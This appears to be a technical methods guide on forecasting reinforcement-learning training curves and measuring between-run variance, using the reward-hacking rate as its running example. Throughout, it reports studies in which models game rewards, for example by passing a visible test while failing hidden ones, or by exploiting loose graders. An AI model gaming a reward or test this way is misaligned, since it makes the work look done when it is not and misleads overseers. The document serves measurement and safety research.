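| Sigmoid | 1,500–50,000 | 0.645 |
| Sigmoid | 5,000–50,000 | 0.645 |
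| Sigmoid | 0–100,000 | 0.655 |

The two curves had ceilings 35 points apart when fitted to the same data, while the ceilings fitted to three smaller replicates of the recipe varied by at most 1.5 points either way.

The shapes of the curves probably explain the gap. A power law flattens from the beginning, but the fitted sigmoid gets steeper until about 4,900 GPU-hours and then flattens. To match the slow early stretch, a power law has to bend very gradually, which raises its ceiling. Dropping the first 5,000 hours removes the stretch it can't match. Far beyond the midpoint, the sigmoid approaches a power law. Khatri and colleagues found that a power law recovered the right ceiling when they fitted it only to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

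The sigmoid's result is a little less impressive than it looks in the table. The fitting program searched only for ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0, although 0.645 is well inside that range. Every sigmoid fit that Khatri and colleagues report for this run includes all the data from 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours. The agreement among the fits therefore shows that the starting point hardly matters, but not how early someone could have made the forecast.

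A successful forecast is also weak evidence about the ceiling, because curves with very different ceilings can make similar forecasts. Assume the starting pass rate was 0.30. A power law with a ceiling of 1.0 that agrees with the sigmoid at 25,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours would predict a pass rate of 0.66 at 100,000, while the sigmoid, whose ceiling is much lower, predicts 0.64.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with a log-linear curve, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They trained a 14-billion-weight model once on mathematics and once on mathematics plus some coding. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The curves fitted the first 200 steps about equally well, so the early fit did not show which would forecast the rest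 better. On AIME 2024, for example, the R² for the mathematics run was 0.981 for the sigmoid and 0.982 for the log-linear curve. After step 200, the mathematics run followed the log-linear curve more closely, while the mixed run levelled off on several tests, as the sigmoid predicted.

Some of the fitted ceilings were meaningless. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, the mathematics run improved from 29.4% to 35.3% in 200 steps, and the sigmoid fitted to those scores had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, warn that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably until a run levels off. For their own runs, which train small models to solve chess puzzles, they use a log-linear curve. It has no ceiling to estimate, but it rises without limit, so it must eventually fail for any score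 that cannot exceed 100%.

### Standard errors from the fit

Curve-fitting software usually reports a standard error for each fitted parameter. The standard least-squares formula calculates this error from the residuals, the gaps between the scores and the curve. It assumes the residuals are independent, but in a training run they are usually autocorrelated.

This makes the standard error too small for two reasons. The formula counts more independent observations than there are, and the fitted curve bends towards any long stretch of high or low scores, which shrinks the residuals and shifts the ceiling. The longest ScaleRL run had about 75 tests. If neighbouring residuals had a correlation of 0.9, like the checkpoints in the invented run, those tests would be equivalent to about four independent observations, and the curve has three parameters to fit. The reported standard error of the ceiling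 could easily be a quarter of the right size. Even a corrected standard error would assume that the curve has the right shape, and for ScaleRL the shape mattered far more than the noise.

Refitting the curve after deleting some of the data is a common check, but its value depends on which data are deleted. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted the same sigmoid to the cumulative solve rate of one long run. Deleting a random half of the data gave ceilings with a standard deviation of only 1.1%. This is weak evidence of stability, because the points that remain carry nearly the same information as their deleted neighbours. Deleting the last 30% lowered the ceiling by 1.6%, which is better evidence because it removes a whole stretch of the run.

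### Runs that left their curves

Khatri and colleagues also fitted curves to recipes modelled on those of other developers. The longer runs followed their curves only when the recipe was stable. Two recipes became unstable as truncation rose, GRPO after about 6,000 GPU-hours and the study's baseline after about 3,500. When GSPO runs diverged, restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-weight model, but the larger mixture-of-experts model kept failing.

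The sigmoid could not have predicted any of this, because a sigmoid that starts below its ceiling can only rise. Khatri and colleagues claim predictability only for stable recipes, but a developer in the middle of a run doesn't yet know whether the recipe is stable. The developer finds out from the same later checkpoints that the forecast is supposed to predict. A forecast for a new recipe is therefore conditional on training staying stable.

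The work on straight-line training paths has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues extended the early movement of a model's weights in a straight line and obtained models that performed about as well as ones from continued training. When they extended the output probabilities instead, the predicted model could outperform the real checkpoints, because the extrapolation missed the collapse that occurred in real training. The extrapolation was useful for building a better model but wrong as a forecast of the run.

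### Other runs, other signals and sudden changes

A successful forecast is evidence that this run continued smoothly on this score. It is not evidence that a second run would follow the same curve, because the run effect can raise or lower early and late checkpoints alike. Testing forecasts on new models requires data from many models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fitted sigmoids to one generation of open models and checked them on the next. The sigmoids transferred well on four benchmarks, but each data point was a separate model.

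Forecasts that work for one score may not work for another. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, forecasts were accurate for mathematics tests but much less reliable for coding and planning. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports smooth, log-linear gains in accuracy as reinforcement learning continued. On some tests, however, the model's reasoning grew longer, shortened sharply under a penalty on thinking time, and then grew longer again, so a curve fitted to the first period of growth would have missed both changes in direction.

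One way of scoring a behaviour can be easier to extrapolate than another. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games and tried to predict results at larger training budgets from results at smaller ones. The average game score did not extrapolate, but an Elo rating based on how often each agent outscored the others on the same set of levels did.

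Averages over many tasks are especially easy to forecast. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) followed AI agents as they worked on 134 long tasks, without any change to the models' weights. Sigmoids fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average score up to hour 12 with a typical error below one point for all five models. But progress on single tasks included long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and reversals. The average is smooth partly because the jumps come at different times. (The scores were also the best so far, which cannot fall.)

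Reward hacking can behave more like one of those single tasks. Suppose, with invented figures, that hacking in a run will follow a steep sigmoid with a ceiling of 6% and an exponent of 10. Halfway to the midpoint, the hacking rate is

$$\frac{6\%}{1 + 2^{10}} \approx 0.006\%$$

so 16,000 test attempts would contain about one hack. A developer who fitted a curve at that point would have almost nothing but zeros. Those zeros fit a run that never learns to hack, and they fit equally well a run whose hacking rate will reach 6%, or 60%, a little later. No choice of curve solves this problem, because the early data contain almost no information about the onset.

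### Setting up the test

A developer who wants a forecast to count as evidence can proceed as follows:

1. Before seeing the later scores, choose the score, the curve, the first checkpoint to include, the cut-offs and the error that will count as failure. Each of these choices can turn a failed forecast into a successful one if the developer makes it afterwards.
2. Fit the raw scores. Microsoft AI plots two of its training curves as averages of three adjacent checkpoints, which is fine for display. In a forecast, an average centred on the last checkpoint before the cut-off would include one from after it.
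3. Forecast from several cut-offs, for example an eighth, a quarter and half of the planned compute, and keep each fitted curve unchanged as new scores arrive.
4. Compare the errors with those of a "no change" forecast, which repeats the average of the last few checkpoints before the cut-off. If the score is still rising, compare them with a log-linear curve as well. A fitted curve that does no better than these has added nothing.
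5. Report every forecast, including those for runs that became unstable or that the developer stopped early. Count a run of later checkpoints near the curve as one success, since neighbouring checkpoints tend to be right or wrong together.

The allowed error has to suit how noisy the signal is. In the invented run, the developer could use the average hacking rate of the first 25 checkpoints on the plateau to predict the average of the last 25. As in the before-and-after comparison, the two averages would typically differ by about 1 point even if the underlying level never changed. On such a stable plateau, the forecast would fail about 63% of the time with an allowed error of half a point, and about 5% of the time with an allowed error of 2 points. However, the larger allowed error would also miss many real changes of 1 or 2 points.

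## Run small-scale replicates and measure their spread

A forecast tests whether one run continues as expected, but estimating the between-run standard deviation, $\sigma_b$, requires running the recipe again. A developer who can't afford to repeat the large run can often repeat a smaller version. If a small run costs 1% as much as the large one, ten replicates add 10% to the cost.

### Shrink the run and change little else

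Reducing a run's compute usually means using a smaller model, smaller batches or fewer steps. Any of these can change the spread between runs as well as the average result, so the developer should keep everything else the same, including the reward, the checker, the algorithm and the mix of tasks.

Even a saving that looks harmless can change the spread. In *What Broke & Why*, the standard deviation across seeds was about a third as large with the 4-bit number format NF4 as with the usual 16-bit format. A developer who used 4-bit weights only for the replicates would probably underestimate the spread of the 16-bit recipe. The spread can also depend on the training method. The three runs in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* that ended almost 15 points apart all trained an input image. When the same study trained two kinds of adapter on the same model and task, the three seeds of each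 kind stayed within 1.6 points of each other.

The small runs also have to reach the same stage of training as the large one. According to the fitted curves for ScaleRL, a run at the smaller setting achieves about 97% of its total gain by 16,000 GPU-hours, and the longest run achieved 98% by 100,000, so it is reasonable to compare their ceilings. In the invented example, replicates that stopped before hacking levelled off would provide no evidence about the plateau.

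### Vary whatever would vary in the large run

*WinDOM* (2026) trains a small model to find items on a screen and lists what its seed controls. Each of its three reinforcement learning runs used a different seed, which changed the choice of 8,000 prompts, their order and the answers the model sampled. All three runs started from the same weights, and the testing involved no randomness. The gap between the highest and lowest accuracy was 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 points on the three tests.

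The seed may be the smallest source of variation. Sahu and Pandey (*Teach it to stop, not just to click*, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter computer-use agent to correct particular mistakes. They crossed several draws of training data with several seeds and measured how much each contributed to the variance in the outcome. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and the rest came from the data draw and residual variation. On the hardest task, the data draw alone accounted for 48%.

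If the claim is about a fixed recipe, the replicates keep the same data, because the data are part of the recipe. If the developer would collect new tasks before the next large run, the claim covers new data, and each replicate needs a fresh draw. Variation in timing is a reason to run the replicates on the large run's asynchronous software, with several servers, since a small run on one carefully deterministic machine would not reproduce it.

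Reusing seeds makes sense when comparing two recipes. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with two algorithms, using the same three seeds for each. The new algorithm's gains were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. A paired analysis gives an average gain of 2.2 points with a 95% interval of about ±0.4. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to ±1.2, because it would include the seed-to-seed variation that the two algorithms shared. In a large asynchronous system, two runs with the same seed drift apart more easily, so pairing would probably help less.

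### Settle the outcome first and keep every run

Each replicate should contribute one number, which the developer should define before the first replicate starts. In the invented example, it could be the average hacking rate over the last 25 checkpoints, measured on the same test prompts in every run. The developer has to choose any threshold at the same time. *SimHack*, for instance, defines onset as the first step where at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks, but a run that plateaus at 6% would never reach that level.

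Researchers who choose the metric later can pick one that flatters their results. Verma compared four ways of stabilising a mixture-of-experts model. One ranked first on held-out accuracy at step 40 but fourth on the highest training reward within 100 steps. Someone who wants a recipe to look reproducible can likewise search for the metric with the smallest spread.

The results should include failed runs. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model ten times on programming problems. The prompt contained one test, the reward depended on passing it, and the other tests were hidden. The paper measured hacking as the share of problems on which the model passed the visible test minus the share on which it passed all the tests.

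| Outcome | Runs | Passed the visible test | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 | 90–100% | 2% |
| Collapsed | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| "Alive and honest" | 1 | 8% | 0% |

The collapsed runs have a gap of zero, so a developer who recorded only the gap would count them as the runs with the least hacking in the sweep. A developer who excluded them as failures would report hacking in seven runs out of eight. Jiang and colleagues avoid both mistakes by giving collapse its own category, although their third label is too favorable for a run that solved nothing. The estimated hacking rate for the recipe is seven in ten, with an exact 95% interval from 35% to 93%.

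A rare failure can also turn up late in a sweep. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026), which trained small models to imitate larger ones, reports every seed it ran. In one setting, a run in the final batch collapsed to 0.9%, so stopping one batch earlier would have hidden the problem. A run that stopped because its reward collapsed counts as a result, but a developer can resume or replace a run that stopped because of a machine fault unrelated to training.

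### How uncertain the measured spread is

Let $y_r$ now be the single outcome of replicate $r$, and $\bar y$ the average over $k$ replicates. The usual estimate of the standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{r=1}^{k}(y_r-\bar y)^2}$$

Some software divides by $k$ instead of $k-1$, which makes the estimated standard deviation 18% smaller with three runs. Sahu and Pandey divide by five when they give a standard deviation of 0.35 for five runs with success rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. Dividing by four gives 0.39.

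A much larger problem is that a few runs leave the true standard deviation, $\sigma$, very uncertain. If outcomes across runs follow a bell curve, the quantity $(k-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a known distribution, called chi-square with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. With three runs, it lies between 0.0506 and 7.38 in 95% of sweeps. Solving for $\sigma$ gives

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{7.38}} \le \sigma \le s\sqrt{\frac{2}{0.0506}}$$

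or 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. The range extends much further upward than downward because three runs can easily land close together by luck. In 22% of sweeps, three runs give an estimate less than half the true value.

This uncertainty also affects plans for later experiments. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that 11 seeds per version are needed, based on a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three runs. It gives a 95% range of 2.3 to 27.7 points for that standard deviation. The number of seeds needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so it could be anywhere from about 3 to about 400.

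### An interval for one new run

Suppose the developer wants a range that should contain the outcome of the next run. Two things separate that outcome from the average of the replicates: the new run's own deviation, with variance $\sigma^2$, and the error in the average, with variance $\sigma^2/k$. The total is $\sigma^2(1+1/k)$. Replacing $\sigma$ with $s$ requires a t multiplier with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, which gives the prediction interval

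$$\bar y \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

The interval for the recipe average is narrower, because it includes only the second source of error.

| Runs | 95% range for the true standard deviation | 95% interval for the recipe average | 95% prediction interval for one new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52s to 6.3s | ±2.5s | ±5.0s |
| 5 | 0.60s to 2.9s | ±1.2s | ±3.0s |
| 10 | 0.69s to 1.8s | ±0.7s | ±2.4s |
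| 20 | 0.76s to 1.5s | ±0.5s | ±2.1s |

As runs are added, the prediction interval narrows toward ±1.96 standard deviations but no further, because the new run still varies however many past runs there are. Most of the narrowing comes from the first few added runs. Going from three runs to five narrows the interval by about 40%, while going from ten to twenty narrows it by only 10%.

In the invented example, suppose the developer runs five small replicates and hacking levels off at 4.6%, 5.2%, 6.1%, 6.5% and 7.6%. The mean is 6.0% and $s$ is 1.16 points. The interval for the recipe average is 4.6% to 7.4%, so at this scale the average is probably below the 8% limit. But a developer who promises that the next run will stay below 8% needs the prediction interval, which for a sixth small run is 2.5% to 9.5%.

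The 1.16 points are not purely between-run variation. Each plateau average also contains an error from fluctuation within its run, which was about 0.74 points for the large run. If the small runs fluctuate as much, the between-run standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{1.16^2-0.74^2}\approx 0.9\text{ points}$$

The prediction interval doesn't require this subtraction, because the sixth run's measured plateau would contain the same kind of error. Five runs are also too few to tell whether $\sigma_b$ is 0.5 or 2 points, since the true spread of the measured plateaus could be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.3 points, a range consistent with both values.

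The range of earlier outcomes can also serve as a prediction interval, without assuming a normal distribution. If $k$ earlier runs and one new run are independent and share a recipe, the new outcome is equally likely to hold any rank among the $k+1$. The chance that it falls outside the range of the earlier outcomes is $2/(k+1)$, which is 50% for three earlier runs and 18% for ten. The range needs 39 earlier runs to be a 95% prediction interval.

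### Earlier work on small numbers of runs

Researchers who trained agents to play video games met this problem long before language model researchers did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended confidence intervals from a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately for each task. The paper found that these intervals were too narrow with three runs per task but good with as few as ten.

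Those ten runs were per task, and the overall score pooled many tasks. A developer repeating one recipe has a single task, and Agarwal and colleagues consider the bootstrap less useful for a single task with few runs. With three runs, for example, the bootstrap draws the lowest run three times in a row with probability 1/27, or 3.7%, and the highest with the same probability. Both exceed 2.5%, so the "95%" interval for the mean extends from the lowest run to the highest. If outcomes are symmetric around their mean, all three runs fall on the same side of it 25% of the time, so the interval covers the mean only 75% of the time.

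Other methods don't solve the problem either. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) checked several kinds of confidence interval on a simple navigation task against an average over 250 runs. Four of the intervals didn't contain that average. A method with weaker assumptions produced one that did, but the paper warns that such intervals can be too wide to be useful.

Agarwal and colleagues also use the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores before averaging. It is a sensible way to compare algorithms when a few extreme scores would otherwise dominate, but it doesn't suit a developer who wants to know how often a recipe fails, because failed runs are among those it discards.

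### ScaleRL's three replicates

Khatri and colleagues fitted a ceiling to each of their three replicates, and the ceilings varied by at most ±0.015, on a scale where 1 means every answer is right. They therefore took 0.02 as a reasonable error margin and used it to judge whether other recipes had different ceilings.

Applying the prediction formula to their figures gives a much wider interval. If $s$ is 0.015, the 95% interval for the ceiling of one new run is

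$$\pm\, 4.30 \times 0.015 \times \sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx \pm 0.07$$

Khatri and colleagues do not report this interval. Their ±0.015 is a maximum deviation, not a standard deviation, but three values that vary by that much have a standard deviation between about 0.013 and 0.017. The interval would then be between ±0.06 and ±0.09. The 0.02 margin is roughly how far apart these three runs were, and a fourth run would have an even chance of falling outside their range.

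The margin is also too small for comparing two recipes with one run each, because the difference between them includes two run effects. With $s$ estimated from only three replicates, the ceilings would have to differ by about 0.09 to be significant at the 5% level. The fitted ceiling was 0.610 with a batch size of 768 answers and 0.645 with 2,048. That difference of 0.035 exceeds the 0.02 margin, but the replicates alone can't rule out chance.

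Other runs in the study suggest that ±0.07 is too wide. Khatri and colleagues trained seven variants of ScaleRL, each with one component changed, and their ceilings all fell within ±0.02. Seven runs with a standard deviation of 0.015 would typically span about that much even if the changes had no effect. If the changes did have effects, the variation between runs would probably be smaller. Counting the variants as extra evidence about the spread narrows the prediction interval to about ±0.04. This assumes that the effects of the changes did not happen to cancel the differences between runs, an assumption that true replicates don't need.

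Both intervals apply only to another run with the replicates' 16,000 GPU-hours and batches of 768 answers, not to the longest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours and batches of 2,048.

### Outcomes that fall into groups

The formulas above assume a bell curve, and they fail badly when some runs develop differently from the rest. In the ten runs by Jiang and colleagues, the hacking gap was between 0.88 and 0.98 in seven runs and below 0.1 in three. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.45, which gives a prediction interval from −0.4 to 1.7. The gap cannot exceed 1, and no run was close to the mean.

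A smaller sweep could have been more misleading. Of the 120 ways to choose three of these ten runs, 35 contain only hacking runs. One such choice has gaps of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.92, and its prediction interval runs from 0.82 to 1.07. The developer would conclude that the recipe leads to nearly the same degree of hacking every time, although three of the ten runs were not hacking runs.

When outcomes cluster like this, the developer should report how many runs fell into each group and the spread within each group. Sahu and Pandey advise against reporting a mean and standard deviation for the same reason. Ten runs on their hardest task seemed to split into a successful group and a failing one, with about a 30% chance of failure. The evidence for two groups is only suggestive (p = 0.07). But if a recipe fails 30% of the time, a developer who does three runs has about a one-in-three chance of seeing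 no failures, compared with 3% for ten runs.

### The spread belongs to the metric

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* trained a model with about 35 billion weights to reason in Greek, using three seeds. Training looked much more repeatable on some measures than on others.

| Outcome | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68.7% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy on logic problems | 35.6% | 56.2% |
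| Answers without the requested final line | 3% | 41% |
| Share of reasoning written in Greek | 100% | 100% |
| Typical length of the reasoning | 132 words | 152 words |

Most of the 7.7-point range in accuracy came from the logic problems. Overall accuracy is the average of three subject areas, so the fall of about 20 points in logic lowered it by nearly 7. In these problems, the model labels a statement true, false or unknown. The study found that one change of seed cut the share of true statements labelled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model began answering "unknown" instead. Accuracy in the other two categories was unaffected. A change in how the model answers one category of problem can therefore look like a general loss of ability.

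The share of Greek was stable, but it was already at its maximum, which left little room for variation, according to the study. Length varied by about 7% of its mean, which is no steadier than accuracy, but this variation was small compared with the effect of training, which cut the typical length from about 1,010 words to 150. By contrast, the range in accuracy was larger than every difference between data sets or training methods measured in the study with single runs.

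These were supervised fine-tuning runs, in which the seed changed only the order of the examples and the adapter's starting values. The study is evidence that spread depends on the metric, but its 7.7-point figure does not estimate the spread between reinforcement learning runs, in which the sampled answers also vary.

Accuracy can also be stable across replicates when other measurements are not. *QLPO* (2026) ran reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-weight model with three seeds. Average accuracy was 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while average answer length was 9,256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,076, or 12%. A developer who needs the spread of a hacking rate has to measure hacking in the replicates, because stable accuracy is little evidence that the hacking rate is stable.

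### One scale or several

A fixed compute budget allows many runs at one small scale or a few runs at each of several scales. If one run at each of three scales uses 1, 2 and 4 units of compute, then three runs at each scale use 21 units, the same as 21 runs at the smallest scale.

Twenty-one runs at one scale would put the true standard deviation between 0.77 and 1.4 times the estimate, and would probably reveal any type of failure that occurs in more than about one run in seven. They would provide no evidence on whether the spread changes with scale.

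Three runs at each of three scales let the developer compare the spread across scales, but each estimate is so uncertain that only a very large change would be detectable. For the difference between two scales to be significant at the 5% level, one standard deviation would have to be about six times the other. The developer could pool all nine runs, comparing each with the average at its own scale, and get a range for the standard deviation of 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate. But pooling assumes that the spread is the same at every scale, which is what the developer wanted to test.

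Published studies mostly run only a few seeds at more than one scale, as *Correctness vs Efficiency* did with models of 7 and 32 billion weights. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the standard algorithm had a standard deviation of 0.46 points at 1.5 billion weights and 0.44 at 7 billion. With three runs at each size, the true values could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 points, so they may differ much more than these estimates do.

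An uneven split is often a better use of the money. Nine runs at the smallest scale and three at the largest also cost 21 units. The nine small runs give a usable estimate of the spread, and the true value should lie between 0.68 and 1.9 times that estimate. The three large runs then provide a check on whether the spread rises with scale. A standard deviation about 2.5 times the small-scale one would be enough to indicate a rise, compared with six times under an even split.

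## Check whether small-scale variance holds at large scale

In the invented example, the developer estimates from five small replicates that the between-run standard deviation is about 0.9 points. Using this estimate for the large run assumes that runs of the recipe vary about as much at large scale as at small scale.

### Transfer of the mean, the variance and the shape

Small runs can predict the average outcome of large runs without predicting how much large runs vary. Even when they predict both, the large runs can fall into two groups that the small runs don't show.

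Even the average result at small scale doesn't always hold at large scale. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a weak grader to reward answers to medical questions and measured the share of newly awarded credit that a reference panel rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 points at all three model sizes. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, found that hacking became less common as models grew from 2 to 32 billion weights, although the lowest rate was still 11.9%. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that training models to answer consistently reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion weights, but in none of the runs on models with 70 billion, where hacking rose by 23% on average.

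Using less data can change the average too. When *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) cut the training set to a random 20% and kept the other settings fixed, reward hacking appeared faster.

A change in the average hacking rate usually changes the spread across runs, because a rate has less room to vary near 0% or 100%. Suppose luck shifts each run's log-odds of hacking, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard deviation of the rate is then roughly $0.2\,p(1-p)$, which is 0.2 percentage points at an average rate of 1%, 1.1 at 6% and 4.2 at 30%. If small models hack in 1% of attempts and large ones in 30%, the spread in percentage points would grow about twentyfold even though the effect of luck on the log-odds stayed the same.

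### Reasons to expect less spread

Larger batches average out more of the randomness in each update. With 16 times as many independent answers per step, the sampling error in the update is a quarter as large.

Scores near a ceiling also vary less. By the same formula, runs with an average pass rate of 95% would have about a fifth of the spread of runs at 50%. But high scores don't guarantee agreement between runs. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) studied agents trained on recorded data and found that, for two of its algorithms, more successful settings often varied more across seeds.

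Another argument is that a wide network averages over more units, so the random details of any one unit matter less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differed between models trained from different seeds, using five pretraining seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then moved apart as they began to use context. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

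This is fairly good evidence of shrinkage in pretraining. It is less direct evidence about reinforcement learning, where replicates start from the same weights and later differ because of sampling and timing. On rare tokens, however, the pretrained models ended training further apart than they began, which averages over all tokens hide. A developer studying a rare exploit should therefore be cautious about evidence from average behaviour.

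### Reasons to expect more spread

Large runs usually last longer, which gives small differences more time to build up. If each step added an independent difference, the spread between runs would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so it would be about 4.3 times as large after 7,400 steps as after 400. Real runs may spread less than this if training pulls them towards the same solution, or more if early differences reinforce themselves.

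Instability is a more serious problem because a few bad runs can dominate the variance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) pretrained language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were at the largest size, 410 million weights, and were the only runs whose training loss spiked. If outliers were equally likely at every size, both would be at the largest size about 4% of the time. This suggests that instability became more common with size, but two runs are too few to estimate how fast.

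Settings can also make a model unstable at a fixed size. *Straight to Zero* (2025) trained a model with 111 million weights five times at each of several learning rates. The runs differed very little except at the highest constant learning rate, where the loss sometimes spiked and didn't always recover. A recipe that is comfortably stable in a small model may be close to unstable in a larger one. Developers may also switch from dense to mixture-of-experts models as they scale up, and *What Broke & Why* describes a kind of collapse that a common form of the update causes in these models.

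Large models may find exploits that small ones never attempt. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the solution to a word game in a file and made it progressively harder to find. Two of the five models hacked in every attempt at the easiest level and in none at the harder levels, while the other models' hacking rates fell more gradually. These models were already trained, but similar differences can appear during training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), some models started hacking and others did not under the same reinforcement learning set-up.

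How an exploit affects the spread between runs depends on how rare it is. Suppose the starting model uses an exploit in one attempt in 10,000. With 256 attempts per step, the exploit first appears after about 40 steps on average, with a standard deviation almost as large. With 4,096 attempts per step, it appears after about three steps on average, so luck hardly affects the onset. But if the starting model uses another exploit in only one attempt in 10 million, that exploit would appear within 1,000 of the larger steps in about a third of runs. Those runs might learn to hack while the others don't.

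Finally, a large asynchronous system adds crashes, delays and out-of-date answers, which replicates on one machine don't have.

Some fairly large models do vary a lot between runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) pretrained a model with 1.3 billion weights using eight seeds. Accuracy varied greatly between seeds on many benchmarks, though one benchmark and the model's ability to predict ordinary text were relatively stable. The Greek reasoning runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used a model with about 35 billion weights and also differed widely in accuracy.

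Other features of the training recipe can affect variance as much as size does. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models along five post-training paths and measured how far each agreed with a political party's positions. The typical standard deviation across three seeds varied about sixfold, from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and path. A developer who uses a different model family for the small replicates could easily mistake a difference between families for an effect of scale.

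### Code training at 7 and 32 billion weights

*Correctness vs Efficiency*, a Meta study from May 2026, is a rare case of repeated reinforcement learning runs at two fairly large model sizes, 7 and 32 billion weights. It trained models on programming problems with rewards of varying strictness, and ran three seeds for each of three of the rewards. The strictest of these three used every test, while the loosest checked only small inputs, so a slow program could earn full reward and then fail on larger ones.

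The standard deviation of the pass rate was about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion weights and 0.5 or less at 32 billion. The study attributes the difference to smaller models being more sensitive to their starting conditions.

The study also reports the rate of resource-limit failures, meaning programs that ran out of time or memory. This rate is a rough measure of how far the model exploits the loose reward, because some of the slow programs also contain bugs. A closer check reclassified between 5% and 32% of the slow programs as incorrect, depending on the setting.

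| Outcome at 32 billion weights, mean ± standard deviation | Loose reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, whole benchmark | 61.7% ± 0.5 | 61.6% ± 0.2 |
| Resource-limit failures, hard problems | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 8.7% ± 0.9 |
| Correctness failures, hard problems | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |

For the model with 7 billion weights, the study plots the spread of resource-limit failures but gives no figures. It reports the same trade-off between the two kinds of failure at both sizes, with results varying much less between seeds than between rewards. The reward's effect therefore had the same direction at both sizes, but the published numbers aren't enough to compare how much exploitation varied at each size.

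Some of the spread at 32 billion weights is evaluation noise. With ten answers to each of 123 hard problems, sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points at a failure rate of 17.3%, and up to 0.8 points at 8.7%. The measured values are only slightly higher. By contrast, sampling could account for at most 1.4 of the 3.3 points for correctness failures under the strict reward. Those runs had almost identical pass rates, so the spread again depends on the metric.

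The fall in the pass rate's spread might also be due to chance. If two sets of runs have the same true variance, the ratio of their sample variances follows the F distribution. With three runs in each set, that ratio has to exceed 39 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, which means one standard deviation has to be more than about 6.2 times the other. From the study's rounded figures, the ratio of standard deviations was about 1.4 to 2 for the loose reward and 3.5 to 5 for the strict one, so neither difference is significant.

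Pooling the three rewards gives six degrees of freedom instead of two at each size, which lowers the required ratio to 2.4. The rounded figures imply a pooled ratio between 1.9 and 2.9, so the result is borderline. Pooling also assumes that the spread doesn't depend on the reward.

Even a clear difference in spread between the two models would not show the effect of size alone, because they differed in pretraining, fine-tuning and the number of learning-rate warmup steps. The benchmark was also harder for the smaller model. The trade-off between slow and incorrect programs appeared on medium problems at 7 billion weights but only on hard ones at 32 billion. A developer comparing spread across sizes should therefore use tasks that are about equally difficult for each model.

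### When clusters split or merge

A standard deviation can be misleading when runs fall into clusters, and the clusters can change with scale. For one task in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

The smallest models all failed. Once a model had enough layers or width, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful runs then rose fairly gradually with size. But the most common score jumped when successes began to outnumber failures, so someone with one run per size could easily see a leap in ability.

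For larger language models, Zhao and colleagues used a substitute for full replicates that needs less compute. They randomized the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 10% multiple-choice questions, the scores of the models with 0.5 billion weights formed two clusters. One was near 0%, because the models didn't answer in the required format, and the other was at or above about 25%, the level of random guessing. The scores of the models with 1.5 billion weights formed a single cluster at or above 25%.

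A developer who measured only the smaller model would have overestimated the spread at the larger size. In a grammar task where models had to turn statements into questions, the same approach would have underestimated it. With three layers, the runs' scores formed one cluster around 70%. With six layers, most runs reached 100% and some scored 0%, because different runs had learned different rules.

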